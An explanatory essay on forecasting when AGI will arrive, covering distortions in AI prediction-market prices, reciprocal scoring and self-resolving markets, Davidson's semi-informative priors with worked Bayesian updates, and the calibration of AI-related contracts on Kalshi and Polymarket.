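Suppose a trader loses nothing by waiting for a payout. She gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before the deadline, and thinks that in a third of those cases money will be useless afterwards, perhaps because the economy has collapsed or because everything she might want is free. A Yes contract then has a 20% chance of paying her a useful dollar. If she saves the purchase price, *p*, instead, that money has a 90% chance of being useful. She is indifferent when 0.9*p* = 0.2, or at a price of about 22 cents.

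Her price for No leads to the same figure. No pays a useful dollar with a probability of 70%, so she would pay up to 70/90, or about 78 cents. She therefore buys Yes below 22 cents and No when Yes costs more than that, and an observer couldn't infer from her trades that she believes 30%. Her price is, in effect, the probability she assigns to AGI given that money still matters. If she also has to wait the nine years without interest, she buys Yes only below about 16 cents and No only when Yes costs more than about 45 cents.

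Money need not become worthless for this to happen. Let *q* be the probability of arrival, and let *w* be the value to the trader of an extra dollar after arrival, relative to an extra dollar if AGI does not arrive. Her indifference price is

*p* = *qw* / (*qw* + 1 − *q*)

If AGI would make her so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a tenth as much to her, then *w* = 0.1, and a 30% belief gives a price of about 4 cents. If she instead expects AI to take her job while she still has to pay for rent and food, an extra dollar may be worth twice as much, and *w* = 2 gives about 46 cents. Here the contract works as insurance, so she will pay more than the 30 cents her belief alone would justify.

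An outsider can see the price but not *w*. A price of 22 cents could come from traders who give AGI a 22% chance and expect money to keep its value, or from traders who give it a 46% chance and expect money to be useless in two thirds of the cases where AGI arrives. Better-informed traders usually correct a mistaken price, but they would not correct this one, because a trader who knows the true probability values the payout in the same distorted way.

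Interest on collateral does not help either, because the trader receives it in the same scenarios as the payout. Selling early might help. If AGI approaches gradually, the contract could rise to 80 or 90 cents while shops and banks still work normally, and an early buyer could sell and spend the money. If AGI comes suddenly, whoever holds the contract is left with a payout of little use, and every buyer has to allow for that risk. Long-term bond prices are another source of evidence and don't require a special contract on AI, but they also depend on how people expect to value money in the future.

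### Bets on extinction

Nobody can collect on a Yes contract for human extinction, so *w* is zero and the formula gives a price of zero for any probability below 100%. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 90% has no more financial reason to buy the contract than one who puts it at 1%, unless she hopes to resell it.

Anyone who buys No, on the other hand, will be paid in every future in which she is alive to receive the money, so her decision depends on the return and not on how likely she thinks extinction is. If she has to wait nine years without interest and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she will pay no more than 70 cents for No, which means a Yes price of at least 30 cents. Such a market would probably have few trades, and any price would be weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

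The standard way around this is to pay the believer first. A sceptic gives her $100 today, and she promises to repay a larger sum in nine years if humanity still exists. Suppose she will spend the money before then and normally discounts the future at 4% a year, which makes $100 today equivalent to $142 in nine years. If she puts the chance of extinction at 30%, she expects a 70% chance of having to repay, so she should accept any repayment up to $142/0.7, or about $203. A sceptic with the same discount rate who puts the chance of extinction at 2% should accept any repayment above about $145. They can settle on a figure in between. If she agreed to repay $170, that would imply she puts the chance of extinction at 16% or more.

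Because the bet is a loan, the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay him after nine years. If he asks her to deposit $170 as security, she has to lock up more than he has given her, which defeats the purpose. The terms she accepts also depend on how much she wants to borrow, which makes her belief harder to infer. A person who would pay 8% interest on an ordinary loan would repay about $200 after nine years, even if she thought extinction impossible. An observer who assumed a 4% rate would conclude that she put the chance of extinction at almost 30%. Two people who know each other also have to negotiate the bet, so it gives one person's terms and does not combine information from many people.

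### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to pay forecasters before anyone knows the answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and rewarding each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. The organiser can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so a question about 2035 does not lock up money for years, and forecasters can be paid for a question about extinction without waiting to see whether it happens.

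A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same, because that is her best guide to their answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares the truth to a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. But the method has other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all submit 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick internet search, or zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom everyone knows to be conscientious, which leaves only the careful answer as an equilibrium.

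They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. All the questions resolved within a month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, and the second for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The third, the control group, entered a prize draw unrelated to their answers. The main measure was each person's average squared error, expressed in standard deviations of the control group's results, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than rewarding accuracy, at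 −0.51 against −0.61.

So people will work about as hard to match experts as to match reality, at least on questions that resolve soon. The experiment is a weaker test of unanswerable questions than it looks, because the experimenters paid the superforecasters on the panel for accuracy, so participants were predicting answers that would be checked against the facts. On a question about AGI in 2035, neither group's answers would be checked this way.

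Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster might hide her real belief if she expects the other group to be biased. Someone who privately expects AGI in 2029 but thinks the other forecasters will say 2045 earns more by saying 2045. They address this by using forecasters with excellent records, whom others have no reason to think biased. This works less well for AI, where superforecasters have been among those who most underestimated recent progress. Both groups could also easily converge by looking up the published Metaculus median and submitting it.

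Private information raises a similar problem, because a forecaster who has learned something important has no reason to use it if the other group doesn't know it. The researchers point out that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them will miss it is only 0.5%. The 10% figure may be fair for an obscure article in a foreign language. For results from an unreleased AI model, each person's chance might be one in a thousand, and the chance that the whole group will miss them is then 95%. The method would then discourage forecasters from using some of the most valuable evidence about timelines.

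In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range catastrophe scenarios. They argue that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the improvement extended only one to five years ahead.

### Markets that resolve themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same idea to a market. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and submit their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last forecast replaces the outcome. The last few participants get a flat fee, and the rest are paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

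The payment formula is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the final forecast *r* in place of the result. A participant who moves the forecast from *p* to *p*′ earns

*r* × ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

A participant who moves the forecast from 20% to 30% earns about 0.08 units if the final forecast is 40% and loses about 0.03 if it is back at 20%. In a version with tradable contracts, a Yes contract would pay 40 cents if the final forecast was 40%.

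Paying people simply to agree with a later participant would tempt them to exaggerate, because two forecasts that agree on 95% score better than two that agree on 60%. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this temptation by placing enough other forecasts between the two. Each later participant brings new information, so one person's exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast, which should also be better informed than any earlier one. They prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

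The proof assumes that participants are risk-neutral, reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, share a common prior, and have private information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AGI. Forecasters often start with different priors, so the final forecast may mostly reflect the last person's prior. Many also rely on the same few trend charts, so a long series of forecasts may add little new information. There are also dishonest equilibria, such as one where everyone repeats the opening forecast. Nobody earns anything in that equilibrium, which makes it unattractive but doesn't rule it out.

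Srinivasan and colleagues present no experiment and call testing the most important next step. Small experiments have tested a simpler design, which pays everyone according to the market's price at an unannounced closing time. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compared it with ordinary markets using six participants and found similar trading in both, but they describe their study as underpowered. In a later experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij (*Self-resolving information markets*, 2020) found that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average, and that their prices moved together more than those of randomly paired markets.

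These results fit what Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call the face-value hypothesis. It holds that traders answer the question as written because its wording is the only basis for guessing the final price that they can all be sure of sharing. The alternative is a version of Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what others will guess. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point to the stock market, where investors also profit from later prices but still consider company earnings. But a company can pay dividends, which give its shares a value apart from what the next investor will pay.

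*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that a market settled at its own price is a bubble with no fundamental value. It also rejects the apparent success of a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The organisers settled that market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected the replication results to settle it when they placed their bets, so their accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets. An AGI market that announced in advance that it would settle at its own price would rely on the face-value hypothesis for a much harder question than any in these experiments.

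### Contracts that resolve before the event that matters

A contract's written rules can also mislead, even if its price perfectly forecasts whether they will be met. Exchanges need criteria that are easy to verify, and a system may meet these years before AI transforms the economy. Suppose a trader gives a 60% chance that some system will meet the criteria by 2035 and a 15% chance that AI will have transformed the economy by then. A contract that pays $1 if the criteria are met is worth 60 cents to her, before any discount for the delay. Anyone who reads that price as the probability of transformative AI will overstate her forecast by a factor of four.

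Naming a test in a contract can widen this gap, because developers may then train their systems to pass it. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. A contract based on such a benchmark could resolve early with little change in AI systems' general ability. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026) relays a warning that a market's price on a scientific risk may reflect only short-term sentiment or the contract's wording.

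Long waits and the risk that money could become worthless give exchanges another reason to choose narrow criteria. A contract on a test that an AI might pass in 2028 ties up money for two years and pays out in an economy that still works much as it does now. Indicator questions have the same advantages. A contract on economic growth reaching several times its historical rate would be much closer to transformative AI, but its buyers might wait decades and would be paid only once the economy had changed so much that they could not know what a dollar would be worth.

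## How to update an arrival date with Bayes' rule

A forecaster without a reliable market price must revise her timeline herself as evidence comes in. Each year that ends without AGI is one piece of evidence. A long run of such years should lower her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives the next year, but the size of the drop depends on what she expected before the run began.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the similar problem of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has a constant but unknown probability of rising each day, and that before any sunrise is observed, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

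Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies this rule to AGI, which it defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Most people date the field of AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried and failed for 64 years. The rule gives a 65/66 chance that they would fail again in the next year, then 66/67 for the year after if they did. Multiplying these chances for all 16 years to the end of 2036 gives a 65/81, or about 80%, chance of failing throughout, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

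Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given the first year of AI research a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Laplace's rule doesn't account for this. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. The chance for the first ten years is over 99% if each attempt lasts a month, and 83% if each lasts two years.

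### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose two numbers. The first-trial probability, or ftp, is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how firmly she holds to that estimate. They are called virtual because the prior treats her as having already watched some imaginary trials, and the ftp is the fraction of these that succeeded. Laplace's prior amounts to one imaginary success and one failure, whereas an ftp of 1/300 with one virtual success amounts to one success and 299 failures.

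After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/ftp + *n*/*v*)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without AGI. With one virtual success, the estimate for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because fifty failures are not very surprising when the annual chance is only 1%. He also thinks ten virtual successes would make sense only for someone who already knew quite precisely how hard AGI was. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

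One virtual success gives a simple formula for longer periods. The chance that the next year fails is (1/ftp + *n* − 1)/(1/ftp + *n*). When we multiply *m* such fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the result is

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m* / (1/ftp + *n* + *m* − 1)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability of arrival in those 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives 20%, the same as Laplace's rule.

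The 64 failures lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, since the formula gives 16/315, or 5.1%, without them. Someone who always thought AGI would be very hard has learned little from its absence. Davidson concludes that decades of failure can't justify a forecast for 2036 much below 5%. Such a forecast has to come mainly from a belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence that his method leaves out.

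The ftp therefore matters most, and Davidson bases it on several comparisons. He lists 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that serious scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he adjusts for them and gets a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate is 1/50. Mathematicians solve notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson has the best data for this comparison, but it is probably the least relevant. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggests a ceiling of about 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any ftp from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

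### Why his central estimate is 8%

The 4.2% figure comes from counting each calendar year as one trial. But AGI seems more likely to arrive in a year when thousands of people work on AI with powerful computers than in a year when only a few dozen people work on it. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. The American research workforce grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson takes this as the normal pace for a field. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year. At that pace, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times the normal number of trials, so the 64 years of failure count as 160 and the 16 years to come count as 40. The formula then gives 40/499, or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the probability,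 but it also adds enough future trials to raise the probability overall.

In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by two more by 2036. He also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, the cost of GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. He set the ftp partly by assuming that one doubling of research effort has the same effect as about five doublings of computing power, and partly from rough estimates of the computation in a human upbringing and in all of evolution. His central result was 15%.

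He then averaged the three versions and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. The range of 1% to 18% comes from choosing cautious or bold values for nearly every input at once:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
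| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of weight on counting failures only from 2000 or later | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Bayes' rule also updates these starting weights. Suppose one version gave a 50% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2020 and another gave 25%. If they start with equal weight, the first should end with twice the weight of the second. Similarly, after the 64 failures, a 20% belief that AGI is impossible rises to 23% if the alternative is an ftp of 1/300, and to 67% if the alternative is an ftp of 1/10, because that higher ftp makes 64 failures much less likely.

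Davidson also calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

### Objections to counting trials

One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong explaining Davidson's model, called the whole approach useless. The commenter argued that no clear-cut "first trial" exists, that nobody could assign it a sensible probability, and that it would have no bearing on later trials anyway.

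Davidson answers the first part by choosing the trial and its probability together. If a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century of research, yearly trials require an ftp of about 1/300 and monthly trials one of about 1/3,600. Both give 4.2% by 2036, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the forecast, but she still needs a basis for the 25%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identifies the historical comparisons, along with the upward adjustments for research and computing power, as the most important part of the framework. I think the commenter's objection is strongest here, since a different list of historical projects could easily change the answer by a factor of three.

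The starting date is also open to dispute. One could start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since antiquity. With an ftp of 1/300, that lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Epoch AI points out that this treats a year in the ancient world as being as likely to produce AGI as a year today. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as only 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rises to about 3%.

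The other main objection is to the constant chance of success. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic, since AGI was more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. Trials based on research effort or computing power partly address the problem, because a calendar year with more investment contains more trials. He also tries a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty. He holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, so that only the timing can change. This shifts probability from the early years to the later ones. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. When the achievements must come in a fixed order, the annual chance after fifty years is still within a factor of about two of the original.

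These models give similar results largely because none of them includes information about how many achievements remain. Davidson left this out on purpose. He wanted to know what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much research and computing power went into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. He warned that the omission probably made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time fell far short of AGI. AI has since improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected, so the omission may now make those figures too low.

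### Why the median date slips

Forecasters often notice that AGI seems to stay the same number of years away. This can happen even when nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the next year if AGI has not arrived yet, is always 5%. Her median wait is then about 13.5 years. If a year passes without AGI, the hazard rate and the median wait stay the same, so her median date moves one year later.

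Under Davidson's formula, each year without AGI moves the median arrival date two years later. The chance of AGI reaches 50% after *m* = 1/ftp + *n* − 1 years. With an ftp of 1/300 and *n* = 64 failures, that is 363 years after 2020, or 2383. One more failure adds a year to the wait, and the wait also starts a year later, so the median becomes 2385. The wait grows because each failure is evidence that AGI is a little harder than the forecaster thought. If she starts with half a virtual success, she learns faster, and the median moves by about four years for each year of failure.

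Other timelines slip less. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years up to 2100, an uneventful year moves her median by only six months. If she is almost certain that AGI will arrive in the 2040s, an uneventful 2027 hardly moves it at all. A slipping date is therefore not in itself a sign of bad forecasting, which matters when testing whether past forecasts moved as Bayes' rule requires.

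### Adding evidence of progress

Evidence of progress can move the date earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to short timelines (AGI arrives before 2035), 40% to medium timelines (between 2035 and 2060) and 40% to long timelines (after 2060 or never). If she spreads the 40% for medium timelines evenly over the 25 years, her median date is about 2054.

Researchers now publish a hard new benchmark, and an AI system masters it within a year. She thinks this had a 70% chance of happening if timelines are short, 40% if they are medium and 20% if they are long. To update, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

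| | Prior | Chance of quick success | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 70% | 14% | 37% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 16% | 42% |
| Long | 40% | 20% | 8% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% | 100% |

Her median date moves forward by about 11 years, to 2043. That is a large change for one benchmark, and it depends on three percentages that she made up. Changing each of them by 20 points shows which matters most:

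| Chance of quick success (short/medium/long) | Posterior (short/medium/long) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 70/40/20 | 37/42/21 | 2043 |
| 50/40/20 | 29/47/24 | 2046 |
| 70/60/20 | 30/52/17 | 2044 |
| 70/40/40 | 30/35/35 | 2049 |
| 70/60/50 | 24/41/34 | 2051 |

The median is most sensitive to the third percentage, the chance that the benchmark would fall quickly even if AGI is far away, which is also the easiest to neglect. Someone impressed by a new system tends to ask whether she would expect its success if AGI were near, and the answer is usually yes. She also has to ask how often benchmarks would fall quickly if AGI were another fifty years away. If developers can train a system to pass almost any fixed test, this would happen often, and the record should move her date by only a few years (bottom row).

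Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Two forecasters who agree on those ratios will therefore make the same update, even if they disagree about how surprising the result was overall.

### Several records at once

Suppose the same system also breaks records on two more benchmarks, and the forecaster would have given each record the same likelihoods of 70%, 40% and 20%. Applying these likelihoods three times would overstate the evidence, because one system's results are probably correlated. It would raise the probability of short timelines from 20% to 70% and lower that of long timelines to 3%.

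This would be right only if, under each hypothesis, success on one benchmark made success on the others no more likely. In practice the records probably have a common cause, such as a larger training run or a new training method. Once she knows the system has mastered the first benchmark, she should expect it to do well on similar ones whether AGI is near or far. She therefore needs the chance of the second record given the first, and of the third given both.

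If those chances are 90% under short timelines, 85% under medium and 80% under long, her probabilities after all three records are 40%, 41% and 18%. The first record raised the probability of short timelines from 20% to 37%, and the next two add only about three and a half points. If she has trouble estimating such chances, she can treat a group of related records as one piece of evidence and ask how likely the whole group was under each hypothesis. A different kind of success, such as a robot that can repair unfamiliar machines, should probably count for more than a fourth exam.

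The version of Davidson's prior based on computing power already allows for larger training runs. A forecaster who starts from it should estimate how likely the benchmark record was given the computing power that went into the system. Otherwise she counts part of the growth in computing power twice, once in the prior and once in the update.

Wrongly assuming independence can also make forecasts too late. Davidson gives an example in which AGI still requires several achievements that researchers have pursued since 1956. Laplace's rule gives a single remaining achievement a 20% chance of success by 2036. If three remain and their difficulties are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8%, and with five it is 0.03%. The chance for three would still be 0.8% if researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 required achievements, because under independence those successes provide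 no evidence about the last three. Most people would conclude from 997 successes that the remaining problems were probably solvable too.

### Results that never reach the forecaster

A forecaster who follows AI through the news will hear about surprising successes more often than about benchmarks without progress. Suppose researchers publish ten hard benchmarks, AI systems master four of them within a year, and she reads only about those four. If she applies the likelihoods of 70%, 40% and 20% to each, her probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 82%.

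If she had known about all ten benchmarks, she would also have counted the six that held out. Each had a 30%, 60% or 80% chance of holding out under the three hypotheses, respectively. The probability of short timelines would then fall to 5%. Both calculations give results that are too extreme because they treat the benchmarks as independent, but the full record lowers the probability of short timelines, whereas the part she saw raised it.

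Learning only that at least one of the ten has fallen should barely change her forecast. On the same assumptions, this was nearly certain under short and medium timelines and 89% likely under long ones, so her probability of short timelines rises only from 20% to 21%. Similarly, a sceptic who collects embarrassing mistakes by chatbots gains little evidence that AGI is far off, since he could find some whether it was near or far.

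The best protection against selective evidence is to choose the questions before the answers are known. If a forecaster writes down ten benchmarks in January with a likelihood for each, she has to count the disappointments in December as well as the successes. Indicator questions on a forecasting platform serve the same purpose if somebody chose them for their relevance and not because a result already looked likely.

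### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the hypotheses the forecaster has listed. If all of them are wrong, it still raises the probability of the one that fits the evidence best, and the posterior may look reasonable.

Suppose she had thought quick success on the benchmark very unlikely, with chances of 3%, 2% and 1% under short, medium and long timelines. If it happens anyway, the posterior is 33%, 44% and 22%, close to the result in the original example. But she had given the event a total probability of only 1.8%. The posterior doesn't show how surprising the event was, because it depends on the ratios between the three chances and not on their size, so she has to check the total as well. When the total is this low, she should ask whether something missing from her list would have made the event likely. Perhaps the questions had leaked into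 the training data, or AI is becoming very good at tests without becoming much better at most work.

She can also reserve some probability for "none of the above". This keeps her from becoming certain too quickly, but she can't easily say how likely any evidence would be under a hypothesis she has not thought of. Davidson mixes several versions of his model and includes the possibility that AGI is impossible, which protects him if one version is wrong but not if they all share an error. For example, his basic framework cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. Changing the weights on the existing versions would not help someone who had good evidence for that belief. Davidson recommends other distributions for forecasters who have a firm end date in mind.

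### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the benchmark result is known, the forecaster assigns short timelines a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 38% chance that the benchmark will be solved quickly, which would raise that probability to 36.8%, and a 62% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 9.7%. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.38 × 36.8% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 20%, the same as her starting probability.

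For every belief and every future observation, today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If she planned to move to 36.8% after a success but stay at 20% after a failure, her expected future probability would be about 26%, which is higher than her current 20%. She would be updating on successes but ignoring failures, even though she assigned likelihoods to both in advance.

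Joe Carlsmith described a related pattern in 2023. Each time a company releases a better model, such as GPT-4, many people who had not worried about the risks of AI become much more worried. This makes sense if they did not expect AI to improve so soon, or if they learned something else, such as that experts were resigning in protest. But someone who already expects the next model to be much better should not expect its release to make her more worried. If she does expect that, she should be more worried now.

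The principle also limits how likely a large update can be. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 50% or more, because a greater chance would push the average of her possible future estimates above 5%. If she thinks she will quite likely be at 50% in a few years, her 5% is too low.

*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* describes someone who studies a subject, changes her mind, and then realises that almost any specific fact would have changed it in the same direction. This would violate the principle if she had known it beforehand, since she could then have changed her mind without learning the facts. If she realised it only afterwards, her earlier probability probably left out something she could have worked out by thinking.

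It is harder to judge someone whose probability has risen in small steps for years without ever falling. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* questions the advice such people sometimes get, which is to notice the trend and jump straight to where it leads. Davidson's formula shows one case where this advice would be wrong. With an ftp of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.22% at the end of 2020. There was a 1 in 364 chance that AGI would arrive during 2021 and raise this probability to 100%. Otherwise it would fall to 3.96%. The weighted average is 4.22%, as it should be, yet the forecaster could be almost certain that her probability would be lower a year later, and lower again the year after that. If she had "updated all the way" to zero, she would have ignored the small chance of arrival that balanced those declines.

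## How well markets and forecasting platforms have predicted AI events

How far a forecaster should move towards other people's forecasts depends on how often those forecasts have been right. The main questions about when AGI will arrive are still open, but thousands of narrower questions about AI have resolved on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus.

### What people trade

Most of the money bet on AI contracts is on model rankings. Each week Kalshi runs a market on which company will have the best model, and settles it using the leaderboard at Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Asterisk objects that AI experts do not consider these votes a credible measure of quality, and that one-week forecasts are too short-term to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy.

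Company valuations attract longer bets. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* opened on 19 August 2026 and expires at the end of 2027. It concerns the first public sale of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By autumn, traders had exchanged $319,365 across eight contracts:

| Valuation | Displayed chance | Cost of Yes | Cost of No | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
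| Under $1.25 trillion | 1.5% | 2.4 cents | 99.4 cents | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6.5% | 7.8 cents | 94.9 cents | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 68.3 cents | 37.3 cents | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21 cents | 85 cents | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1 cents | 96.8 cents | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | under 1% | 0.6 cents | 99.7 cents | $17,232 |
| Over $2.50 trillion | under 1% | 0.3 cents | 99.8 cents | $12,378 |
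| No sale by the end of 2027 | 2% | 2.5 cents | 99.3 cents | $10,447 |

The displayed chance is roughly the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. In the leading range, a buyer of Yes pays 68.3 cents and a seller gets 62.7 cents, so the page displays 65.5%. The 7% for $2.00–2.25 trillion is much less precise because the best offers are 3.2 cents to buy and 11.1 cents to sell. Someone who bought Yes in all eight contracts would pay $1.14 for a guaranteed $1.

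In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed two earlier markets on Anthropic after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. By Bayes' rule, traders first treated the news as nearly three times as likely if Anthropic was going to miss the target as if it was going to reach it, and a few days later as not quite twice as likely. The other market, a futures contract, implied that the company would be worth about $550 billion when its shares went on sale. If the shares are sold at the valuation Polymarket's traders later expected, the futures contract's estimate was too low by a factor of about three.

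The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025, under the contest's time limits, below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The market resolves to yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has done it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had.

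Contracts about AGI claims need the closest reading. At one point in 2025, Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI a 27% chance of announcing AGI that year, and Kalshi's gave it 24%. Both contracts depended on the company or an official representative announcing that it had created AGI, whether or not it had. Manifold's traders gave a 14% chance that AGI itself would arrive that year, defined as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. These prices are compatible, because a company might announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and say nothing. Announcements can also be ambiguous. For example, a trader could argue that Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" met the criterion.

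### How well prices match frequencies

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le grouped the trades by subject, size and time to resolution, and for each group fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, events happen as often as the prices imply. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which is the longshot bias that Page and Clemen found on Intrade. On Kalshi, the average *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 at more than a month. In politics it reached 1.73. With *a* set to 0, those slopes give the following probabilities:

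| Price | Last hour (*b* = 0.99) | Over a month, average (*b* = 1.32) | Over a month, politics (*b* = 1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 cents | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 30 cents | 30% | 25% | 19% |
| 70 cents | 70% | 75% | 81% |

Le has no AI category, so a reader who wanted to correct the price of a 5-cent AGI contract wouldn't know which column to use. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a group called "other", which Le doesn't analyse. The correction depends on the subject, since short-term weather prices on Kalshi err in the opposite direction, by being too extreme.

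In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) measured the bias by traders' losses. They recorded the closing prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and, where possible, daily prices for up to ten days before closing. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Small forecasting errors can cause large percentage losses on cheap contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their stake on average.

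These prices all date from the last ten days before closing, so the cost of tying up money can't explain much of the bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce it with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The price of a cheap AGI contract could be too high for both reasons, because sellers want compensation for a long wait and buyers may overrate a remote chance. The bias appeared in all five of their trading-volume groups, including the most heavily traded, but it was weaker in 2025.

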